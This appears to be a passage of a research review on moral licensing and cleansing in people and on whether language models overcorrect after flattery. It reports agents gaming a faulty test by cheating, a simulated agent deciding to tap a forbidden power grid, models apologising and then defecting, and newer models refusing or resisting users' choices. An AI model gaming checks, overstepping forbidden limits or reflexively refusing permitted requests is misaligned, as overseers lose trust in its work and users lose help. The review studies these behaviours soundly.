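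The results seemed to support a moral balance. People were less generous after positive words than after neutral ones, and more generous after negative words. But each group had only 14 to 17 people. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) calculated a licensing effect of 0.62 for the donations (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 1.35) and 0.59 for the filters (−0.12 to 1.30). Both intervals include zero, so neither comparison shows on its own that positive words made people less generous than neutral ones.

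### What happened when others tried again

Blanken and colleagues repeated the donation experiment with 105 Dutch students and the filter experiment with 150. They then ran both with 940 Americans online. Licensing didn't appear in any of the three studies. When they combined their results with those of the two original experiments, the licensing effect was 0.07, with a range of −0.20 to 0.35.

The writing task may partly explain why the studies found no licensing. In each study, roughly half the participants wrote about someone else or negated the words, as in "I am neither a very caring nor compassionate individual". But those who followed the instructions showed no licensing either. In 2009, Aquino and colleagues had used the same kind of task and found that people who wrote about their good qualities became more helpful. Studies using this task have therefore found licensing, the opposite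 effect and no effect.

Monin and Miller's first experiment replicated better. The Many Labs 3 project repeated it at many sites with more than 3,000 people and found licensing in both men and women. The effect size was about 0.15, less than a fifth of the original figure for men.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the second experiment as a registered report, in which reviewers approved the plan before data collection. They recruited Americans online and kept 932 after exclusions, which gave them a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.25. The effect was 0.08 (range −0.14 to 0.30) in the police scenario and −0.38 (range −0.61 to −0.14) in the cement scenario. The negative effect in the cement scenario means that people who had been offered an outstanding woman in the first task were less inclined to prefer a man in the second.

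Participants without credentials preferred men and White people more strongly than those in the original study. This doesn't fit the explanation that Americans have become less prejudiced since 2001, leaving little prejudice for a good deed to release. That explanation also wouldn't account for the reversed effect in the cement scenario. A reviewer suggested to Xiao and colleagues that choosing the woman reminded participants of the controversy over positive discrimination and made them careful to say that sex shouldn't matter, but the data don't test this.

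Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the published literature to avoid picking unusually weak ones. They repeated these studies with samples two and a half times as large as the originals, which gave 25 findings to compare.

| | Original findings | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (good deeds lead to more good) | 4% | 20% |
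| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

Eight percent of the 25 findings is two, and one of those was only marginally significant. Effects were smaller than the original in 80 percent of cases. The main reservation is that all the replications were online, where participants may feel that nobody is watching them.

### Why the published average is too high

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 licensing effects and found an average effect size of 0.31. This is modest but clearly above zero, which is hard to reconcile with so many failed replications. The most likely reason is publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish significant results and leave the others unpublished.

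This bias is worst when studies are small. Suppose the true effect is 0.15 and many laboratories test it with 15 people per group. At that size, a result is statistically significant only if the observed *d* is at least about 0.75. Most laboratories will find a smaller effect and may never publish. The few that reach significance by chance will report an effect at least five times too large, so the average of the published studies will be inflated too.

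Licensing studies were often too small. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that they averaged about 130 participants. With 65 people in each of two groups, a study would have only about a 40 percent chance of reaching significance even if the true effect were 0.31 standard deviations. Yet 73 percent of the original findings in Donnelly and colleagues' sample showed licensing, more than one would expect if the unsuccessful studies had also been published.

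Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for the missing studies. They first cleaned the data behind two earlier meta-analyses. One had recorded an effect of about 0.5 as more than 3, because the original paper had labelled standard errors as standard deviations. Both had entered the three failed replications of the writing experiment with the wrong sign. Kuper and Bott also merged results that came from the same participants. This left 76 effects, which averaged 0.27 before any correction for missing studies.

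Their first correction, PET-PEESE, compares small studies with large ones. If every study were published, the results of small studies would vary more, but their effects shouldn't be larger on average. If they are larger, small studies with weak results have probably gone unpublished. The method fits a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, then extends the line to a standard error of zero, as in an infinitely large study. In Kuper and Bott's data, the line predicts an effect of about 0.45 for a study with 15 people per group, 0.04 for one with 500 per group, and −0.05 at zero error.

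The other correction, a selection model, uses significance instead of size. It estimates the average effect, how much the true effect varies between studies, and how much less likely a nonsignificant result is to appear in the data. The estimates are the combination of values that best fits the observed results.

| Estimate of the licensing effect | *d* | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Kuper and Bott's data, uncorrected | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
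| Selection model | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| PET-PEESE | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |

The selection model leaves a small effect and PET-PEESE leaves none. At a *d* of 0.18, a person who has just done good would behave worse than one who hasn't in about 55 of 100 random pairings, compared with 59 at the uncorrected 0.31.

PET-PEESE corrects too much if researchers deliberately ran larger studies where they expected smaller effects. That seems unlikely here, since nobody knew in advance which licensing effects would be small. The selection model corrects too little if journals also accept results that just miss significance, and licensing researchers did sometimes count such results as support. When Kuper and Bott allowed for this, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower, though they hadn't planned this analysis. The true average is therefore probably below 0.18, but a small positive effect remains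 possible.

Unpublished studies also found little moral licensing. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 published effects, with an average size of 0.26, and 67 unpublished ones, with an average size of 0.02.

### Whether people need an audience

Rotella and colleagues think the failed replications have another cause, the lack of an observer. They think people behave well partly to earn a good reputation, which takes less effort to keep than to earn. Someone who has just impressed an observer can therefore relax a little, but good behavior that nobody sees earns no reputation. If they are right, licensing should be common in face-to-face experiments and rare online, where most of the recent replications took place.

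To test this, they sorted experiments by whether anyone could see what participants did. They measured effect sizes with Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same as Cohen's *d* but corrects for a slight overestimate in small samples. They corrected for publication bias by averaging 36 statistical models with different assumptions about it.

| Was anyone watching? | Effects | People | Uncorrected *g* | Corrected *g* |
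|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others were present but not directly watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Yes | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

After the correction, the results from watched participants were about nine times as probable if licensing exists as if it doesn't, while those from unwatched participants were about nine times as probable if it doesn't exist as if it does. An effect of 0.51 would be substantial: if we paired people who had done good with people who hadn't, the person who had done good would behave worse in about 64 of 100 pairs.

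However, that figure comes from only 11 effects with about 50 people each, and its 95 percent range runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Publication bias distorts small studies like these most, and no correction can do much with only 11. Rotella and colleagues also compared experiments that differed in many other ways, so something other than the audience may explain the difference.

Experiments that directly varied the audience have produced conflicting results. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes three. Kristofferson and colleagues found licensing only when people performed both acts in public. Greene and Low found it only when the second act was private. Monin and Miller found it even when the second audience seemed unconnected to the first, although a good reputation with one audience shouldn't help much with another that knows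 nothing about it.

Xiao and colleagues asked participants how much they cared about their reputation in general. If licensing depends on reputation, moral credentials should have had a larger effect on people who cared more about theirs, but they didn't. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the study was online and people can care about their reputation without feeling watched. A large, preregistered experiment that randomly assigned people to be watched or not would be a much better test.

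### When one good deed leads to another

Many psychologists would have predicted the opposite of licensing, an effect called moral consistency. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they are like partly by noticing what they do, so someone who gives to charity may conclude that she is generous and give again.

The best evidence for consistency comes from foot-in-the-door experiments, in which a researcher makes a small request and then a larger one. In a 1979 experiment, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood than people who had not been asked to help. Ferguson and colleagues combined experiments of this kind in which both requests were for a good cause. The average effect was 0.44 toward consistency, with a range of 0.29 to 0.59, and a PET-PEESE analysis showed no sign of publication bias.

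Across all 217 effects in which people began with a good deed, licensing and consistency nearly cancelled out, leaving an average effect of 0.04 in favour of licensing. Licensing appeared reliably only when the second act was bad, such as cheating, rather than a smaller good deed, such as giving less to charity. The average effect for bad second acts was 0.25, but correcting for publication bias with PET-PEESE reduced it to −0.04.

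Ferguson and colleagues also checked whether licensing appeared where the credits and credentials accounts say it should.

| Conditions | Prediction | Average effect (positive = licensing) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly bad act in the same area as the good deed | Credits: no licensing, because of hypocrisy | 0.25 |
| All other combinations | Credits: licensing | −0.03 |
| Ambiguous act in the same area as the good deed | Credentials: licensing | −0.16 |

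Both accounts fit the results poorly, since licensing appeared where the credits account rules it out and consistency appeared where the credentials account predicts licensing. But the test is rough, because Ferguson and colleagues treated any failure to do good as ambiguous and any harmful act as clearly bad. A person could easily defend some harmful acts, such as preferring a man for the cement job. When they judged ambiguity case by case, all three averages were close to zero, which supports neither account but removes the apparent reversals of their predictions.

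Researchers have proposed many conditions that might determine whether a good deed leads to licensing or consistency. Donnelly and colleagues list several, including how recent the deed was, whether it required any sacrifice, and whether the person sees it as progress toward a goal or as a commitment. Most of these ideas come from single experiments. The theory of a moral balance can explain both good and bad behaviour after the fact, but it cannot yet predict which will occur.

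### Washing hands and making amends

"Moral cleansing" has two meanings, and some researchers use the term almost literally. Zhong and Liljenquist reported in 2006 that people who had been thinking about unethical acts became more interested in soap, wipes and other cleaning products, as if to wash off the guilt. This became known as the Macbeth effect. There is little reason to rely on it, because Brian Earp and colleagues reported in 2014 that they had repeated one of the experiments several times, with larger samples from different countries, and found no such effect.

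The other meaning of moral cleansing is making amends, as when someone who has lied gives more to charity. Légeret (2021), in *Moral Cleansing*, distinguishes the two meanings and studies only amends. A failure to replicate the soap experiments is not evidence about whether people try to repair harm they have done, or do good elsewhere to feel better about themselves.

The evidence for moral cleansing is better. Ferguson and colleagues combined 132 effects, from about 14,400 people, in which participants first did, recalled or imagined something bad. Participants who then had a chance to do good did more of it than a comparison group, with an average effect of 0.27 and a range of 0.18 to 0.37. One bad act did not reliably lead to another under any set of conditions.

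The 0.27 average for making amends is uncorrected, however. The licensing effect looked about as strong before correction, at 0.25 for harmful second acts, and disappeared afterward. The effect for making amends may hold up better, but its uncorrected size gives no reason to assume that.

The replications by Blanken and colleagues also included the negative words. They tested four times whether people would make amends, twice with donations and twice with the factory filters. They found the effect once, when Americans who had written about themselves with negative words pledged more to charity than those who had used neutral words. Combined with the original experiments, the average effect was 0.04, with a range of −0.11 to 0.20. However, writing "greedy" in a story about oneself is milder than being greedy, so the task may have been too weak to make people feel they had anything to repair.

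Légeret proposes that people make amends only for lapses they can't help noticing. A small lapse goes unnoticed or changes a person's idea of what is normal for her, so she keeps repeating it. A large one conflicts with her view of herself, which prompts her to make amends. This would explain why the same person makes amends only sometimes.

To test the idea, Légeret had 615 people count the ones in tables of ones and zeros. They could choose a large table, which earned a charity 10 cents, or a small one, which was quicker to finish but cost the charity a cent. Their own pay was the same either way. In the middle part, Légeret made the small tables slightly shorter for one group and much shorter for another, to tempt people away from the generous choice. In the last part, the small tables went back to their original length.

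| Share of choices that went to large tables | Before | During the temptation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added temptation | 39% | 35% | 34% |
| Mild temptation | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| Strong temptation | 39% | 23% | 33% |

People recovered from the strong temptation but not from the mild one, as the proposal predicts. But the strongly tempted group only returned to the level of the group that had faced no added temptation. If they had wanted to make up for a lapse, they should have done more for the charity than that group did. A simpler explanation is that the small tables had become less attractive again, so people went back to their usual choices.

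The mildly tempted group's failure to recover would be harder to explain that way, but its decline over the whole experiment wasn't significantly larger than that of the group with no added temptation. Légeret also used the size of the temptation as a proxy for how noticeable the lapse was, and didn't measure whether people noticed it. Légeret describes the paper as preliminary. The proposal is reasonable, but this experiment gives it little support.

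Many licensing studies compare people who recalled a good deed with people who recalled a bad one. If the second group gives more to charity, the first may have felt licensed to give less, or the second may have been making amends, and only a comparison with a neutral group can show which. About a quarter of the effects that Rotella and colleagues collected came from comparisons with a bad deed, so some of the evidence for licensing may be evidence for cleansing instead.

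### How much an analogy can carry

The evidence for moral licensing in people is too weak for the effect to serve as a model for anything else. The best estimates are close to zero when people have no audience, and although the effect may be real when they do, that evidence comes from a few hundred people. The evidence for moral cleansing in the literal sense of washing is even weaker.

Making amends is the strongest candidate, but the effect is weak even before correcting for publication bias. With an effect of 0.27, someone who had done wrong would go on to do more good than someone who hadn't in about 58 of 100 pairings. Whether a person behaves well therefore depends mostly on things other than their last misdeed. Even if the correction left the effect unchanged, it would be a poor guide to what any one person does next, and a worse guide to what a language model does.

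The usual explanations of why people make amends also involve guilt or a threatened self-image. If neither is present, similar behaviour could have a different cause.

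## Whether a model can make up for its own earlier flattery

Moral cleansing and moral licensing are both claims that what a person has done changes what she does next. To find either in a model, a researcher has to include the model's earlier responses in the conversation, but Ben Natan and Tsur opened a new session for every prompt.

### No earlier act to make up for

Answering a prompt doesn't normally change a language model. The model can draw on a previous exchange only if the text of that exchange is in its input, either earlier in the conversation or in a saved memory. The bet prompts contained no such text, so Ben Natan and Tsur could have run them in any order and expected the same lean toward the friend.

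If a model overcorrects to make up for earlier flattery (moral cleansing), it should overcorrect more after flattery than after a neutral exchange. The experiment couldn't test this because no conversation came before any of the bets. The model may overcorrect whether or not it has flattered anyone.

### A habit left over from training

A defender of "moral remorse" could still point to preference training, where flattery does come before correction. The model produces some flattering replies, and low scores then steer it away from them, perhaps too far. Its behavior in the bet would then be a habit left over from training that resembles cleansing. This fits Ben Natan and Tsur's guess that human feedback about fairness caused the lean.

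It is a reasonable guess, but it loses most of what made the comparison with people interesting. A fixed habit can't respond to how badly or how recently the model has flattered someone. The correction also comes from the developer rather than the model, and the research on whether people make amends would no longer be relevant to the bet. Only reactive compensation remains, and it can be explained without any past flattery.

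The four models tested give no evidence that the worst flatterers turn hardest against their users when a friend could lose a bet, though four are too few to rule this out. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured their users both with and without a bet, and one of the two models that turned against their users had shown no clear lean toward them without one.

### What models do when they have a past

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, ran the most direct test of licensing and cleansing in models so far. They asked eight small open models to play a person such as Alex, gave them one line about something Alex had done the week before, and asked for a decision. In one case, a utility company has credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and he can return all of it, half or nothing. The earlier deed was good, bad or neutral, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. La Cava and Tagarelli also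 rotated the letters of the options so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

The table gives the change in the probability of the most moral choice, in percentage points, compared with a neutral deed. The 95 percent ranges are in brackets.

| | After a good deed | After a bad deed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 (2.6 to 17.8) | −5.6 (−13.8 to 1.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 (0.9 to 7.6) | −1.0 (−4.0 to 1.7) |
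| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 (−2.0 to 10.1) | −0.5 (−7.0 to 5.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 (1.2 to 5.7) | −1.9 (−4.4 to 0.1) |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 (0.1 to 6.6) | −2.2 (−6.2 to 2.0) |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 (0.6 to 3.0) | +0.9 (−0.1 to 2.0) |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.4) | −1.5 (−3.3 to 0.0) |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 (−0.1 to 0.6) | +0.1 (−0.2 to 0.5) |

Licensing would appear as a negative shift after a good deed, and no model shows one. Cleansing would appear as a positive shift after a bad deed. Only Ministral shows a notable one, and its range includes zero. Ministral comes from Mistral, whose larger model tended to side against its users in the bet, but a shift of less than one point is very weak evidence. When La Cava and Tagarelli listed several bad deeds instead of one, Ministral and Qwen did move toward the moral choice, though Qwen's shift was hard to see in the probabilities. In general, the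 models behaved consistently, with good deeds leading to more good deeds.

However, these models were playing a part. A novelist who knows that Alex helped a neighbour last week would probably have him return the money too, whatever her own morals. Three of the models were also more likely to make the moral choice when the good deed was done by someone other than Alex, so part of the effect may come from the moral tone of the prompt.

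*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something closer to a model's own past behavior. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass the tests. Of the agents that could see only honest work by their teammates, 4 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

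That result is about imitation, but Vaid also presented the accepted cheat to some agents as their own earlier attempt. Of these, 72 out of 84 (86 percent) cheated again, slightly fewer than the 84 out of 84 who copied the same cheat from a teammate. The gap may reflect some restraint, but cleansing would require these agents to cheat less than agents with no cheat in their past. In a separate experiment, agents who had no such history, but knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, cheated 44 percent of the time. Seeing a cheat of their own therefore seems to have made agents more likely to cheat.

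Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70 percent of the time if the conversation continued, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Most of the effect disappeared without the conversation, as expected if a model's past affects it only through text.

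Vaid's results don't show that agents cheated again because they had cheated before. The agents had also seen a method that worked and a label that amounted to permission, and either could explain why they cheated again. Not every model showed the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so it had nothing to make up for. Cheating on a test also has no obvious victim, unlike flattery at a friend's expense.

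Models sometimes make amends when a prompt offers them a way to. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. They told each model what it and its opponent had supposedly just done. The model could then apologise, take over some of the opponent's penalty points as compensation, and choose its next move. The next table covers cases where the model had defected against a cooperative opponent.

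| | Paid compensation | Average payment | Cooperated next, among those that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 100% |

No model paid anything after a round in which it had cooperated, so the payments depended on the past that the prompt supplied. This is the best evidence that a model's behaviour can resemble making amends, but it isn't evidence of overcorrection. The defector had no penalty points and the opponent had ten, so a payment of five would make them even. No model's average payment was higher than five. In 9 of the 14 cases where Claude paid, it then defected again.

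Giving the points away also involved little sacrifice, because they had no effect on anything later. The points went to the player who had supposedly been wronged, whereas the friend in a bet was not harmed by any earlier flattery of the user. A model that compensates people it has wronged might therefore still have no reason to favour the friend.

### Why a confession proves little

Asking Claude whether it ruled for the friend to make up for flattering the user would be simpler, but its answer would be weak evidence, as an informal experiment shows. A Claude model had to split $100,000 between two AI researchers. In one version, their profiles also contained chat logs in which one was polite to the model and the other was rude. Over 100 runs, the polite researcher received $54,788 on average with the logs and $55,891 without them. The logs therefore shifted about one percent of the money,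 on average, to the rude researcher.

The experimenter then added a notice asking the model to reflect on its decision, including whether anything other than merit had influenced it. Another model rated the replies for guilt from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.37. The score didn't rise when the model had favoured the polite researcher more. In one run, the model gave the rude researcher $60,000 and said it might have gone out of its way to avoid favouring the polite one.

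In that explanation, the model confesses to overcorrecting, which could be true of that run. The averages don't rule it out, because runs that favoured the polite researcher could have cancelled out runs that favoured the rude one. But the model also confessed when the split showed no sign of bias, so we can't use its confessions to identify the biased runs. The question was leading, and a model that tends to agree with people may agree that it has done wrong, so the confession may itself be sycophantic.

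Apologies in the Prisoner's Dilemma were no more reliable. Ufeoshi and colleagues found that Mistral Large 3 apologised and then defected in all 30 trials of one condition in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. In a simulation reported in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), an agent running on Qwen 2.5 72B decided to tap a forbidden power grid and, before doing so, planned to help others later because it would feel guilty. A model can express guilt or offer to make amends when it has done nothing wrong, or before it does something wrong. Researchers therefore need to count a model's verdicts to find out whether it compensates for earlier flattery.

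### A test with two turns

No published experiment seems to have made a model flatter a user and then measured how it judged her next dispute. In *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, Hua (2026) registered a plan to study a related effect, in which people avoid learning whether a selfish choice hurts someone. Hua expects no such effect in a language model, reasoning that a model has no moral self-image to protect. But each decision in the plan is independent of the others, so the results won't show whether one act changes the next.

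A proper test could begin with a user mistakenly claiming, for example, that bats are blind. The researcher would write three replies in advance: one that agrees, one that corrects her, and a neutral one that only confirms that her note is saved. The user would then describe a dispute with a friend about something else, and the model would say who was right. The safeguards suggested for a rerun of the bet, such as neutral letters and a separate count of refusals, would apply here too.

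The user's mistake has to be the same in all three versions. Someone who has just been wrong about bats is a little more likely to be wrong again, so a fair judge might trust her less in the dispute. If only the flattering version contained a mistake, this reasonable caution would look like an attempt to make up for the flattery.

In half of the conversations, the user would also complain that the assistant had flattered her. One reason to include this is Légeret's proposal that people make amends only for lapses they notice. But a complaint is also an instruction, and Christian and Mazor reversed GPT-4.1's lean just by telling it not to favour the user, without any earlier flattery. The user should therefore also make the complaint after some neutral replies, when it is false. If the verdicts shift equally in both cases, the model is following an instruction. To be making amends, it would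 have to shift its verdicts more when the complaint is true.

| Explanation | After flattery | After a correction | Effect of a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleansing | Shift against the user | No change | Larger if the model did flatter her |
| Licensing | No change | Shift toward the user | No clear prediction |
| Consistency | Shift toward the user | Shift against the user | No clear prediction |
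| Standing habit | No change | No change | No change |
| Following instructions | No change | No change | Shift against the user, whether or not the complaint is true |

The second and third columns show shifts relative to the neutral reply with no complaint. Even a clear shift against the user after flattery could have a cause unrelated to flattery. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "Yes" or a "No" in a model's earlier turn and then asked a different question about the same subject, for example whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. The earlier answer affected the later one in all 22 open models, shifting it in the same direction or the opposite one depending on the questions and the model. A model that has just written "Yes, you're right" might therefore be less inclined to agree again, whether or not it was flattering the user. A fourth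 version, in which the user makes a correct claim and the model agrees, would measure this effect.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a user challenges an answer, the balance between giving in and correcting a real mistake depends on how much the model may write before answering again. A test that allows only one word might therefore miss a correction that would appear in an ordinary conversation, so the researcher should test both one-word and conversational replies.

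Finally, a reply that the researcher wrote isn't quite the model's own act, so some conversations should use prompts that reliably lead the model itself to flatter. In others, the researcher could attribute the same flattering reply to a different assistant. Cleansing predicts a shift only when the flattery is the model's own. If another assistant's flattery has the same effect, the model is reacting to flattery in the text rather than making up for its own.

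## Whether training against flattery teaches judgment or a blanket push the other way

If the lean toward the friend is real and doesn't come from anything earlier in the conversation, the most likely cause is training. Some developers have trained their models to flatter people less. That training might teach a model to judge whether a user's claim deserves agreement. It might also teach the model to agree less with everyone, or to push back whenever a request looks like a bid for approval. A test that counts only flattery would show an improvement in all three cases.

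### Where flattery enters

Shapira and colleagues treat preference training as a reweighting of the model's possible replies. Training multiplies each reply's initial probability by *e* to the power *β* × *r*, where *r* is the reply's score and *β* sets the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If agreeing replies score higher than correcting ones, they become more common. The change is largest when the model was about equally likely to agree or correct before training, and close to zero when it almost always did one or the other.

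Their remedy subtracts a penalty from a reply's score only when the reply agrees with a user who is wrong. They derive the smallest penalty that stops preference training from making such agreement more common. The next table uses invented numbers to show why the restriction matters. Replies that agree with the user score one point more than replies that correct the user, *β* is 1, and before preference training the model agrees with 20 percent of users who are wrong and 80 percent of users who are right.

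| Penalty on agreeing replies | Agrees with a user who is wrong | Agrees with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 92% |
| One point, only if the user is wrong | 20% | 92% |
| Two points, whoever is right | 8% | 60% |

The last row shows an overcorrection. Without a penalty, errors for the user outnumber errors against her by 40 to 8, and the blanket penalty reverses those numbers. A score that counts only flattery would still rank the last model best of the three. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty, and the penalty requires someone to know which users are wrong. That is easy to establish for a claim about the height of a mountain but hard for a quarrel between flatmates, where a developer may have little to go on except whether the reply agrees with the user.

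Most flattery may start before preference training, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model. It then learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, before going through preference training. Yang and colleagues ran SycEval, ELEPHANT and an older test in which users describe their beliefs before asking for an opinion. In all nine combinations of model and test, the fine-tuned copy's sycophancy score was at least 92 percent of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

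This doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause of the flattery. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the three models may have learned flattery from those answers. The three models are also small, and big laboratories may train theirs differently.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) find two behaviours with different origins. The first is moving toward a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model they tested did this, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger with a poor record. Later training mostly kept that ranking of sources. The second is dropping a correct answer when the user says it doesn't seem right but gives no reason. The three base models they could test this way mostly kept their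 answers, while versions with further training dropped theirs more often. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned version did this most, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage.

The two studies' results for base models differ. In Yang and colleagues' version of SycEval, base models abandoned correct answers 59 to 78 percent of the time. But SycEval's rebuttals escalate to arguments and citations, and the models answer in free text, which base models do badly. Yao and colleagues used an objection with no supporting argument and read the answer from the probabilities of the option letters. The safest conclusion is that flattery has several sources, so a correction aimed at one could easily be too weak for some situations and too strong for others.

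### Newer models and the word "right?"

The problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o. Axios' *AI sycophancy* reports that ChatGPT had congratulated users who said they had stopped taking their medication, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it "glazes too much". According to Parikh, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes the withdrawal and a new training signal aimed at sycophancy. Anthropic has since trained models on conversations about relationships for the same purpose. Outsiders can't inspect most of this training, so they have to infer its effects from how the models behave.

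Parikh's study of everyday choices is the best evidence of overcorrection. It covered 45 models when it first appeared in July 2026 and 106 by October. Half of the 20 choices are matters of taste, such as a cat's name, and half are more consequential, such as which job to take. Parikh asked each question four times.

Suppose a model says yes to Luna 70 percent of the time and to Willow 20 percent of the time when the question is neutral, an average of 45 percent. When the user adds "right?", the rates fall to 60 and 10 percent, an average of 35. The model's score is the change in the average, −10 points. Subtracting the averages cancels out the model's preference for Luna and any constant tendency to say yes. It wouldn't cancel out a tendency that varies with the wording, but when Parikh used letters in place of "yes" and "no", 48 of the 49 models whose scores had been clearly below zero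 still scored below zero.

| Family | An older model | A newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 Haiku: +7 | Sonnet 5.5: −39 |
| GPT | 3.5 Turbo: +4 | 6.1 Sol: −28 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: +16 | 3.8 27B: −16 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: +4 | 3.8 Flash: −9 |
| Grok | 4.20: +5 | 4.7: −3 |
| DeepSeek | R1: 0 | V4 Pro: +4 |

Five of the six families moved from above zero to below it. Across the 59 models in these families, later releases tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.50 (zero would mean no relation, and −1 would mean that every later release scored lower).

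The shift toward resistance is better established than the flattery it supposedly replaced. Among the older models in the table, only Qwen has a score significantly different from zero, and that score fell to zero when Parikh used letters. Scores also haven't declined steadily. Haiku 5.5, the newest Claude in the study, scores −14, while Opus 5.5 scores −19. Some scores near zero are uninformative. Claude Opus 4.8 answered yes to only 1 percent of the neutral questions, so adding "right?" could hardly lower its agreement.

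OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B, which scores −28, came out in December 2024, and GPT-4.1, which scores −16, came out two weeks before the rollback. Newer models are also more capable, and Parikh's data can't separate the effect of capability from that of training against flattery.

### A reaction to wording

The models' growing wariness of "right?" doesn't seem to be a sign of good judgment, because they don't consistently hold back in other cases where the user's preferred answer is clear. A good adviser might hold back when asked for confirmation, since the person may want reassurance more than advice, but she should then do the same whenever she can tell which answer the person wants.

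The 24-point rise in agreement after "I've settled on Luna" is the clearest sign, since the user's wish is at least as plain there as with "right?". GPT-5.6 Luna, which shares the cat's name by coincidence, agreed 28 points less often with "right?" and 48 points more often with the settled preference. Arguing with a settled decision may be pointless, so Parikh also tried "I'm leaning toward Luna", which leaves the decision open, on the 45 models in the first version of the study. Of the 17 that had resisted "right?", 15 agreed with the leaning user at least as often as with a neutral one.

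Similar phrases had the same effect as "right?". Models that resisted "right?" also resisted "correct?", and the two scores correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.29 for "right?" and the settled preference. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points on average. Part of that increase is reasonable, since a model can agree both that Luna might be the better choice and that Willow might be. But the gap was still 21 points when the user asked whether to go with Luna, where that explanation applies less.

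The pattern resembles reactive compensation, except that the trigger is a turn of phrase instead of someone who visibly stands to lose. Parikh is more cautious, noting that the test can't tell a learned cue from a judgment that happens to follow the phrase. A person also read 47 of the longer replies that began with "no", and about half were refusals or some form of "it depends", not disagreement. The newer models may therefore be declining to endorse a choice between two reasonable options rather than taking the other side.

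The sign of the score also depends on the neutral question. Parikh asked about each choice in three ways.

| Neutral question | Agreement when neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" | Models that agreed significantly less / more with "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% | 35 / 8 |
| The same, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | 59% | 14 / 12 |
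| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | 81 / 0 |

The models look balanced with the second wording, and nearly all of them look resistant with the third. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scores −19 with the first wording, −2 with the second and −51 with the third. Agreement with "right?" changes less between wordings than agreement with the neutral question does. If a new wording raises neutral agreement by 10 points, agreement with "right?" rises by about 6, so the score falls by 4 even though the model may be no more opposed to its user.

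A score of −39 therefore depends on the prompt's wording and doesn't measure a fixed amount of hostility to users. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since models that score lowest with one wording also tend to score low with the others. But even the generational shift varies with wording. It is weaker when the prompt names both options, where it comes largely from the GPT family, and it disappears with "Should I go with Luna?" because older models resist that wording too.

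Parikh also looked for the stage of training that produces the resistance, using four open models with published copies from different stages. None of the copies showed it. Their scores ran from −3 to +16, and later training either raised them or left them unchanged. OLMo 3.1 32B, for example, went from +9 as a base model to +16 after preference training. Later training also produced the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" in all four models. The resistance in the newest commercial models may come from a training step that these open models lack, and training against flattery is an obvious candidate. But nobody has shown this, and capability could again explain the resistance instead.

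### A prompt that helps most models and pushes one too far

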